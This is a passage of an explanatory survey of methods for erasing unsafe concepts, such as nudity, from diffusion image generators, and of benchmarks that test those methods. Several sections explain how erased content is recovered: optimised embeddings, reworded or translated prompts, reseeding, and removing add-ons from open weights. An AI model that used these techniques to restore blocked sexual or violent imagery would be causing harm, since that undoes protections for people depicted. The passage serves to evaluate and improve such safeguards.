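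In England and Wales, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Mai and colleagues report that the government had not yet put the scheme into operation as of November 2026.

Mai and colleagues suggest that organisations with legal permission could repeat stand-in experiments on real material. They could compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one and publish only the two success rates. If the difference was similar to the one for children wearing glasses, other researchers could rely on the harmless test with more confidence. Even with legal permission, generating an image of a real victim harms that person again, and the work can traumatise the people who do it.

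## How a trained model is edited to drop a concept

Editing can take far less computation than retraining on filtered data. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 hours of GPU time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) edited version 1.4 with only 1,000 small updates to its weights. On the same 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original version 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 and 134 from the edited copy. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder from version 1.4, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

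### Steering a model without changing its weights

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced the test prompts in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, a site that stores images with the prompts used to make them, for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The resulting set, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), became a standard test for editing methods. Stable Diffusion 1.4 responded to the set with inappropriate images 39% of the time. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language, so blocking offensive words would have stopped very few of the prompts.

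Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction to the guidance formula, for a text S that lists unwanted content:

ε̂ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · (ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅) − γ)

γ = μ · (ε(zₜ, S) − ε(zₜ, ∅))

The difference in the second line is the direction of the unwanted content, so subtracting γ steers the image away from it. The method sets the weight μ separately for each number in the latent, and makes it zero where the prompt is not leading towards that content. It can also leave the first few steps unchanged, which preserves the picture's layout.

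At the strongest setting, the share of images flagged as inappropriate fell from 39% to 9%. The classifiers wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless images, so the true figure may be much lower. Steering also reduced an ethnic bias. Given neutral prompts about people's bodies, Stable Diffusion produced nudity more than 75% of the time for Japan, against an average of 35% across 50 countries. A slightly weaker setting cut these figures to 12% and 9%.

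The method needs no training, but the network makes three predictions per step instead of two. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) timed three later methods that also act during generation and found that they slowed a fast model by 14% to 126%. They estimated the extra cost at roughly $110 to $960 per million images. Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model themselves can turn it off.

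Steering depends on the model having learned what the unwanted content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues, unlike advocates of strict filtering, advise against removing all such content from the training data. But their results show that filtering and steering can be combined, because steering worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data had been filtered for sexual content.

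### Fine-tuning away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method behind the figure of 134 images, builds similar steering into the weights. A frozen copy of the original model provides a target for the edited model's prediction:

target = ε(zₜ, ∅) − η · (ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅))

Here c is the name of the concept, the bracket is the concept's direction and η sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, so the concept's direction is 0.1. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the prediction for an empty caption stays at 0.2, a prompt that names the concept now pushes the picture away from it. Guidance at s = 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.3, where the original model gave 0.7.

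The developer needs no training images. The edited model partly denoises an image, using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that unfinished image, and a small update moves the edited model towards the target.

The effect depends on which weights the developer changes. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoising network. It suits concepts that people have to name in the prompt, such as an artist's style. In a small study, 13 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that each picture was by a given artist. The average for generated imitations fell from 3.21 to 1.12 after the edit. ESD-u changes the denoising network's other layers, which help draw a thing whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues chose it to remove nudity because many I2P prompts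 produce nudity without mentioning it. Neither version changes the text encoder.

Stronger edits remove more of the concept but also do more damage to the model's pictures of other things. The last column of the table shows this damage as the drop in a classifier's accuracy at recognising ten kinds of ordinary object in the edited model's pictures.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
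|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest edit to the strongest removes about half of the remaining nudity, at almost five times the damage.

Whole classes of objects were harder to remove cleanly. When the researchers erased ten classes one at a time, average recognition fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings. The researchers wrote that users could not circumvent the edit even with access to the model's weights, but later tests cast doubt on this.

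### Mapping a concept to a neutral one

ESD specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, have the developer choose a replacement, which they call an anchor. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor is "cat". Training minimises

average of ‖ε(zₜ, a) − ε(zₜ, c)‖²

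where a is a prompt with the anchor and c is the same prompt with the unwanted concept. The first prediction stays fixed during each update, so the model learns to treat "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as "a cute little cat". If the anchor's prediction in the running example is 0.22, guidance gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.22 − 0.2) = 0.3, an ordinary push towards a cat.

The method first generates 1,000 images of the anchor from 200 prompts, and the edit takes about five minutes per concept. Changing only the text embedding, the numbers that represent the concept's name, did slightly less harm to related concepts than changing the cross-attention weights, but a small spelling mistake was enough to bypass it. The cross-attention edit still worked despite such mistakes.

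A related method, Forget-Me-Not, needs no anchor. According to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, it pushes the attention from the image to the concept's name towards zero, and the model then draws what it would have drawn if the prompt had left the name out.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Kumari and colleagues had first tried a simpler idea, gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, the error in the model's noise predictions. Gradient ascent raises it on images of the unwanted concept. Their version minimises

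max(1 − L, 0) + λ · ‖w − w_old‖

where L is the loss on those images and w stands for the weights. The pressure stops once L reaches 1, and λ limits how far the weights can move. Even with these limits, the method damaged closely related concepts more than anchoring did. A likely reason is that a high loss rules out the old prediction without specifying a new one, so the weights can move in many harmful ways.

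A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on some task. To remove a concept, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on that concept and then subtracts the change from the original:

w_new = w − α · (w_tuned − w)

If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, subtracting the whole change (α = 1) from the original weight gives 0.44. The method requires one fine-tuning run, after which the developer can try different values of α without further training. The subtraction alters every weight that fine-tuning moved, including weights the model also uses for harmless content.

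Both methods need examples of what the developer wants to remove. Collecting or generating them is unpleasant but possible for violence or pornography, and generally illegal for CSAM.

### Solving for new attention weights

Closed-form edits avoid this problem because they use only text. They calculate the new weights directly from a formula, without generating images or training.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply the idea to cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding by two tables of weights. One product, the key, helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect, and the other, the value, determines what it contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces both tables. For each, it finds the W that minimises

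Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the words to erase (E) and pulls the output for each one towards vᵢ, the old output for its replacement. The second covers the words to preserve (P) and holds their outputs where they were. The best W is

W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

An invented example shows what happens to words on neither the erase list nor the preserve list. Each word has two numbers, the first for swirling brushwork and the second for ordinary painting, and the old table leaves every input unchanged. The developer erases "Van Gogh" by mapping it to "painting", which is (0, 1), and preserves another painter with a partly similar style. "Starry Night", the title of a Van Gogh painting, is on neither list.

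| Word | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| "Van Gogh" (erased) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The other painter (preserved) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "Starry Night" (on neither list) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) |

The formula gives a new W with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), which treats both listed words exactly as the developer wanted. "Starry Night" moves in the same direction as "Van Gogh" but only 35% as far, and it keeps more than half of its swirling brushwork. It lies between "Van Gogh" and the preserved painter, so erasing the first moves it towards the replacement while preserving the second limits how far it moves. An edit can miss slang for a sexual or violent concept in the same way. The developer could add missing words to the erase list, but only those they think of.

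Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a short list of words does not determine the whole table. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE, describes an extra term that guarantees the formula has a solution and helps preserve other concepts. Its own method sets many of the new table's entries to zero.

A UCE edit takes less than a minute. It can also correct stereotypes, for example by adjusting the output for "doctor" until the model draws doctors of different races about equally often. In a test with 1,000 artist names, the researchers erased some and preserved the rest. After 100 erasures, the CLIPScore on ordinary captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1. After 500, it was 21.1 and FID had risen from about 14 to 72, which means the model had become much worse at drawing anything.

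#### Traces in the rest of the prompt

A text encoder mixes information between words, so traces of an erased word can remain in the embeddings of nearby words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *MACE* by taking a prompt about a puppy and replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt. The model still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore starts by editing the surrounding words. To erase "airplane", it maps the other words in a prompt about an airplane to the same words in a prompt about the sky. It then trains a small LoRA add-on for each concept, which weakens the concept's influence in the parts of the picture where it would appear. Finally, another least-squares formula merges the add-ons into one set of weights.

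The LoRA training concentrates on the later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is still a vague face that could become anyone's, so changing those steps could spoil pictures of other people called Paul.

MACE can erase 100 concepts together, but it has to generate images and train an add-on for each one. *TRCE* (2025) returns to a closed-form edit, which targets the end-of-prompt marker. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method called EMCID that makes more than 1,000 changes at once. A developer may also need to remove more concepts over several years as new complaints arrive, and each new edit can disturb the earlier ones. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) addresses this problem.

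All these methods change how the model responds to text and leave most of the denoising network as it was.

### Training against inputs that bring the concept back

In the example above, the input (−0.33, 1.33) now produces (1, 0), the output that "Van Gogh" used to give. There may be no ordinary word with that embedding, but the edit has moved the old output to another input rather than eliminating it. Several methods search for such inputs and erase them too.

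Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use only formulas to do this. Their method, RECE, makes an edit like UCE's, calculates an embedding that would regenerate the erased concept, maps that embedding to something harmless, and repeats. The process takes about three seconds.

AdvUnlearn, also from 2024, combines the search with fine-tuning. It alternates between finding an altered prompt that makes the model produce the concept and updating the weights so that the prompt stops working. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes it as an extension of ESD, with a penalty for changing the model's response to a set of harmless concepts. Its developers tried editing different parts of Stable Diffusion and found that editing the text encoder gave the best resistance to adversarial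 prompts. That version leaves the denoising network unchanged, so someone with the weights could replace the edited encoder with an original copy.

STEREO first repeatedly erases the concept and searches for inputs that bring it back. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, using all the inputs it has found. This avoids the damage that repeated edits can accumulate. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier trained a small added component against learned adversarial prompts, while limiting its effect on other concepts.

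These searches make an edit require more computation, and each one covers only the kinds of input it looks for. They can also make the edit remove too much. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of an edit to remove garbage trucks that also suppresses tow trucks.

Their method, PARSE, ranks the words in the text encoder's vocabulary by how similarly they steer denoising to the unwanted concept. It then removes the concept's directions from the values in cross-attention:

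v_new = (I − EEᵀ) · v

The columns of E are the directions to remove, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Before applying the formula, PARSE removes from E anything shared with the words to keep. In the two-number example, "Van Gogh" would become (0.36, 0.48), a weaker version of the preserved painter, whose own output would not change. PARSE then searches for inputs that still produce the concept and adds a new direction only if it does not conflict with the words to keep. If an input relies entirely on what the concept shares with those words, PARSE adds no direction for it.

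### Pruning neurons and switching off features

Another approach is to find the parts of the denoising network that represent the concept. ConceptPrune finds neurons that are active when the model generates the concept and removes them. This requires no training, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so removing it can impair the model's ability to generate all of them.

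A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these mixed signals. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity x as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activity from the list:

f = σ(W₁(x − b) + a)

x̂ = W₂f + b

W₁, W₂, a and b are learned, and σ is a simple function that sets many features to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so individual features often correspond to something a person can recognise. To suppress a concept, the software lowers the values of the features associated with it and passes the reconstructed activity to the rest of the network.

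SAeUron does this every time the model makes an image. Xiahou and colleagues found that it increased generation time by 73%, and a user with the weights can disconnect the autoencoder. Their method, ConceptACP, uses the autoencoder only during editing. It identifies the cross-attention block most strongly associated with the concept, calculates what the block's output would be with the relevant features turned down, and trains only that block to produce that output. The edited model doesn't need the autoencoder, so it runs at its original speed.

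On SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in one step, ConceptACP's success rate at removing four concepts was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Training a single block also took 46% less computation than training through the full generation process. However, the method requires first training a good autoencoder for the model, and it leaves the other blocks unchanged.

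*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses added components more selectively. At each layer, it measures how much of the activity lies along directions linked to the concept, and turns its component on strongly only when that share is high, so pictures without the concept should change little. The original weights stay frozen, which makes the method convenient for a company running its own model but also easy to remove from an open-weight model.

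### Editing the text and image encoders

Safe-CLIP, the encoder that gave the lowest unsafe rate in Friedrich and colleagues' tests, changes how a model reads its input. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, fine-tuned both halves of CLIP, one for text and one for images. They wanted the edited text encoder T to satisfy

T(unsafe sentence) ≈ T₀(safe version of the sentence)

where T₀ is the original encoder, and they set the same goal for images. If this works, a generator receives much the same numbers for a violent street scene as for a peaceful one.

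The training data consisted of 165,000 synthetic examples, each with a safe caption and image and an unsafe version of both. Two parts of the training loss pull the embeddings of unsafe items towards those of their safe partners. Two others keep the embeddings of safe items where they were, so existing models can use the new encoder without retraining. The table shows the share of outputs that classifiers labelled unsafe.

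| Model and input | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P prompts | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers' own unsafe prompts | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA, describing nude or pornographic images | 62.6% | 26.7% |
| LLaVA, describing images of harm or discrimination | 22.2% | 11.7% |

The reduction was far larger on prompts made the same way as the training data than on I2P, whose prompts came from real users. The I2P result is probably a better indication of how the encoder would perform in practice.

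One edit can therefore help both image generators and models that describe images. Another test measured how often CLIP models retrieved a pornographic image when given sexual text. Ordinary CLIP did so 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on the filtered DataComp collection and 8.4% for Safe-CLIP. In this test, editing worked much better than DataComp's filter.

Safe-CLIP leaves the image generator unchanged and works only for models that use a matching CLIP encoder, which rules out models such as Lens. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a successor, checks for side effects on 11 ordinary image-recognition benchmarks, including pets, flowers and cars.

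### Choosing a better replacement

Research since 2025 has paid more attention to what a model should draw in place of an erased concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied this using 25 kinds of object in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one kind at a time, generated 500 images of each of the others and counted how many of those images a classifier still recognised.

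Erasing a concept mostly damaged the model's ability to draw similar things. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but had little effect on vehicles. The exceptions were objects that the original model already drew poorly, such as an oboe, which it drew worse whatever the researchers erased. Cultural clothing and ceremonies that were rare in the training data may be at similar risk, because the model may also draw them poorly.

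The researchers then compared replacements for the same concept. A synonym did the least damage but also removed the least. An unrelated concept worked about as well as an empty prompt, and both harmed related concepts. The best choice was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a replacement automatically and can blend several concepts into one.

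Replacing a concept with a close relative makes sense for dogs but is less obviously right for unsafe content. The closest replacement for a gory scene may be one with slightly less blood, which a developer may not want either.

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, choose a replacement for each picture. They pair an unsafe image with an edited version that changes only the unwanted part, such as the same person in the same place but with clothes on. Their training target has the form of ESD's, with the safe partner in place of the empty caption:

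target = ε(safe) − η · (ε(unsafe) − ε(safe))

The model therefore learns to keep the person and the background, whereas ESD often changes the whole scene. But someone has to make and check the pairs, so the method cannot be used for content that is illegal for anyone to generate.

### Removing content with rewards

The methods above give the model a specific prediction or output to imitate. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, instead let the model generate pictures and reward the acceptable ones. This is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward has two parts:

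reward = λ₁ · safety + λ₂ · alignment

A pornography classifier provides the safety score. Used alone, it would give a blank wall the top score, so the alignment score checks that the picture still shows something relevant. To compute this score, a captioning model describes the picture, a filter deletes sexual words from the description, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the remaining text. A further term favours pictures of clothed people and is meant to preserve the model's ability to draw humans.

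ForceForget trains LoRA add-ons in the cross-attention layers, along with a small adapter for the last four positions of the encoded prompt, and leaves the original denoising weights frozen. The approach suits concepts that are hard to define in words but easy for a classifier to recognise. It is slow because the model has to keep generating images during training. Rewards alone took many rounds to remove the content, so the researchers added the adapter. The result can be no better than the classifier, because the model can get a high reward by generating unsafe pictures that the classifier misses.

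### Transformer, video and autoregressive generators

Most of these methods were designed for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and not all carry over to newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive text inside generated images, found that the original form of ESD did not fit Stable Diffusion 3, which predicts a velocity (a design known as flow matching). Even on Stable Diffusion 1.4, strong ESD edits damaged harmless text in the images as well as offensive words.

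ESD's basic idea still applies to flow-matching models if the developer replaces each noise prediction in its formula with a velocity. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), which removes several concepts at once from these models, describes an earlier method that makes this substitution and also suppresses attention to the concept's name. Another method treats a concept as a direction in the velocity and removes it without training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies rewards to flow-matching models.

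Closed-form edits depend on the network's architecture. UCE needs a layer that processes text separately from the image. Many recent transformer generators process text and image tokens in the same layers, so changing how the model processes a word can also affect parts of the network that process the image.

Autoregressive generators produce an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. MACE can't be used on them because they have no denoising steps. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that UCE and LocoEdit still work on autoregressive generators that have cross-attention. LocoEdit changes only the layers most responsible for the concept.

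Video generators such as HunyuanVideo 1.5 also predict velocities, so a developer could in principle use the adapted form of ESD on them. Training would take more compute because each example contains many frames. Choosing what to erase would also be harder. An assault, for instance, may look harmless in each frame and be recognizable only from how people move, and an edit that removes weapons or blood would leave that movement intact.

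## Tests of what an edited model still holds

When a prompt names an erased concept and the edited model draws something else, the picture doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or still holds it but no longer draws it for that prompt. Even an unedited diffusion model draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so a model that had lost the concept could do the same.

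### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues built a set of tests to distinguish two kinds of edit, which they call avoidance and destruction. Avoidance only redirects guidance, while destruction makes the concept itself unlikely. After destruction, a prompt for the concept should produce something similar that the model can still draw. They expected destruction to resist unusual inputs better than avoidance, but to do more harm to other concepts.

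Seven of the methods from the previous section were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each method erased ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a French horn, and three art styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol), one at a time. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object under each test. Its last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that the edit should have left alone.

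| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned input | Altered wording | Partly finished image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
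| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

On ordinary prompts every method looks successful, with the erased object in fewer than 5% of the pictures. The other tests separate them.

### Searching for an input

The learned-input test keeps the edited weights fixed and uses example pictures of the concept to find an embedding, in effect a made-up word, that makes the model draw the concept. UCE's rate rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, so its edit had mainly cut the link between the concept and its name. The rate for gradient ascent stayed at 0.6%.

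A high score on this test does not quite prove that the knowledge survived. Developers also use this technique to personalise a generator with an object it has never seen, so the made-up word may itself carry some information about the concept. A model trained without the concept would be a useful control, but the study did not include one.

The altered-wording test searches for text that brings the concept back. Ordinary text can carry much less detail than a freely chosen embedding, so recovering the concept with text is better evidence that the model still holds it. This test also succeeds less often, at 26.8% for UCE. RECE resisted it well (7.2%) but did badly on the learned-input test (58.2%), even though its edit finds and erases embeddings that restore the concept. Resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

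### Giving the model part of a picture

Two further tests give the model visual context. In inpainting, the edited model fills in the covered middle of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the object in 77.7% of the pictures that the unedited model completed and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those that the edited models completed.

These figures may overstate how much of the concept each edited model still holds, because the classifier was given the whole picture and the covered square was only about a fifth of it. A church, for example, might be recognisable from the uncovered part alone. The researchers also used CLIP to compare only the filled area with the concept's name, which is more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. The task vector method scored 25.9, and its model filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry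 Night* even though it had resisted the learned-input test.

In the other visual test, the unedited model begins a picture and the edited model finishes it. STEREO's rate was 21.2% when the unedited model did the first 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and 3.2% when it did only the first 5. The rate for learned inputs was 6.3%. The early steps set much of a picture's layout, so some of the recovered concept may come from the unedited model's steps. The test is useful for diagnosis but isn't a realistic route to misuse, because anyone able to run it already has the unedited model.

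### Adding noise and following the edit

The noise test uses an ordinary prompt and no pictures. It adds extra random noise during denoising, so that the model produces a wider range of the images it could make, and keeps the one of 24 results that best matches the concept. The rate for ESD-u rose from 1.0% to 27.7%. Choosing the best of 24 gives a higher rate than a single attempt would. For some methods, the extra noise explains only part of the rise. UCE's rate was already 16.9% with a common sampling procedure that adds a moderate amount of noise, compared with 21.9% in the full test.

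Models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO mostly resisted added noise, but in some cases the noise brought back the erased concept of a church after both input searches had failed.

Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew as they strengthened the edit. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures tended to settle on a consistent substitute, as the researchers had predicted for edits that destroy a concept. The two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. This is the weakest of the tests, because an edit that only avoids a concept can also produce a consistent substitute.

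The methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Accuracy on those concepts was 52.2% for gradient ascent and 52.8% for STEREO, compared with 75.0% for UCE. A model that draws everything badly will also score low on recovery, but this explains only a small part of the gap between 0.6% and 71.2%, since the gradient ascent model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably.

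Destruction and avoidance are better understood as the ends of a range. STEREO resembles destruction when a test searches for inputs that bring the concept back, but resembles avoidance when it completes a picture that another model started. The study covers only objects and styles. Lu and colleagues leave abstract concepts such as violence, which has no single appearance, to later work.

### Changing only the starting noise

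Most of these tests require the model's weights or control over the denoising process, but an ordinary user can change the starting noise by asking for another picture. Many safety tests fix this noise with a number called a seed so that other researchers can repeat the tests.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, checked whether testing each prompt with only one seed hides failures. They ran 200 prompts for nudity with the benchmark's standard seed, then ran each prompt with 20 other starting noises. The last column of the table shows how often nudity appeared with these other noises, counting only prompts that had looked safe with the standard seed.

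| Method | Nudity, standard seed | Nudity, 20 seeds | Nudity returning on "safe" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The highest figure, 55%, which the researchers emphasise, comes from Forget-Me-Not. That method had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, so the last column covers only the remaining 48.

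For most methods, the overall rate hardly changed with the number of seeds, so a test with one seed and many prompts can estimate the average well enough. But it cannot show that a particular prompt is safe. At a 7% chance of failure per picture, a user of the ESD model would have up to a 77% chance of at least one failure in 20 tries. The chance is lower if a few prompts cause most of the failures.

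Komaei Koma and colleagues think the cause lies in how the edits are trained. The concept appears clearly from only some starting noises, so an edit that samples noise at random wastes many of its limited updates on pictures that were already safe. Their remedy weights each starting noise x by

w(x) = A(x) / average of A

where A(x) is a classifier's confidence that the resulting picture shows the concept. If four starting noises give confidences of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The edit then concentrates on the noise that still causes trouble.

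With this change, ESD's failures fell from 510 to 201 of the 4,000 pictures, and image quality stayed about the same. The researchers scored the results with a different classifier from the one that guided the edit, and human reviewers broadly agreed with its results. SalUn, which changes only the weights most involved in the concept, had 88 failures, but its FID was 23.0, compared with 17.8 for the unedited model.

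### Damage to related concepts

FID and CLIPScore, measured on everyday captions, can miss damage to the concepts closest to the erased one. To test for this damage directly, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, erased 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten characters or products, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, they wrote about 10,000 varied prompts and picked the 100 dictionary words closest to the concept by CLIP score. The first two columns of results are averages over these four categories.

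| Method | Erased concept still appears | Related words drawn correctly | Unsafe content still appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| Kumari and colleagues' anchors | 30.1% | 52.8% | 43.8% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 50.2% | 33.9% |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.7% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 34.4% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
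| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 27.2% |

Receler removed the most unsafe content but correctly drew only about half as many related words as the unedited model. UCE correctly drew nearly as many as the unedited model but barely reduced unsafe content. Selective Amnesia, which adapts a technique for training models on one task after another, took more than 476 hours of computing and damaged the model the most.

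Erasing one concept can damage others that people would not think of as related. Erasing Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, reduced the number of recognisable bananas from 8 in 10 pictures to 1 in 10 with Receler and 2 in 10 with ESD. With MACE, some bananas were the wrong colour. These samples are small, but they suggest that the edits removed some of Pikachu's colour and shape along with the character.

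Moon and colleagues also translated prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The anchoring method cut celebrity images to 2.2% in English, but the rate was 12.8% in the other languages. For unsafe content, MACE's rate with translated prompts was 35.4%, slightly higher than the unedited model's 32.2%. An edit that a developer checks only in English may therefore do little for people who use other languages, though the test covered only five European ones.

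UCE came first when the researchers averaged each method's rank on nine measures, although it was sixth of seven at removing the target concept. The average weights image quality, speed and removal equally, but a developer trying to keep out sexual or violent images would need to weight removal far more heavily.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports similar damage in tests of five methods on EraseBench, a set of more than 100 concepts. The concepts are grouped by how they are related: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of a larger category, and common pairs such as the sun and moon. The damage was greatest for artists. Before editing, CLIP recognised the style of a similar, unerased artist in 69.0% of pictures. After editing, it did so in 61.0% for UCE, 40.3% for ESD, 27.4% for AdvUnlearn and 22.8% for Receler.

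Pictures of related concepts also had more visible faults, such as misplaced body parts. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures made before and after a model was edited, and mostly preferred the earlier ones. All eleven came from the researchers' institution, but their judgments agree with the automatic scores.

Amara and colleagues then tried to protect the related concepts. When they erased "cat", they added "tiger", "panther" and similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve. The generated tigers improved, though some faults remained, but cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. This is a direct example of the trade-off, because cats and tigers have so much in common that protecting one helps to preserve the other.

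Amara and colleagues' main experiments may somewhat overstate the damage, because they used an empty prompt for methods that need something to replace the erased concept. Bui and colleagues had found that this harms related concepts more than using a closely related concept as the replacement. Amara and colleagues did try more specific replacements, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, but these did not consistently improve the results.

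Similarity to an erased concept may not predict all the damage that erasing it does to other concepts. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, point out that earlier work on this problem erased at most four concepts and assumed that only similar ones would be damaged. They propose erasing each concept in a set separately, then having each edited model draw every concept in the set. For 50 concepts, this means 50 edits and 2,500 combinations to check. In one of their examples, erasing George W. Bush damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger. The method does not explain such patterns, but it could reveal damage that nobody had thought to look for.

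### Why results for one method differ

Published results for the same method can differ widely. UCE left the erased object in 4.4% of pictures in Lu and colleagues' study and in 41.8% for the similar-looking objects in EraseBench. Its nudity rate on prompts naming the concept was 35.5% with Komaei Koma and colleagues' standard seed, but zero in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The prompts, classifiers and settings all differed, so none of these numbers is a fixed property of UCE.

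*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents shared software meant to fix this. The software runs 12 methods through nine measures and publishes the results for nudity on a leaderboard, which should make comparisons fairer. However, nearly all the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so the ranking may not hold for newer generators with different designs.

### What the newest methods claim

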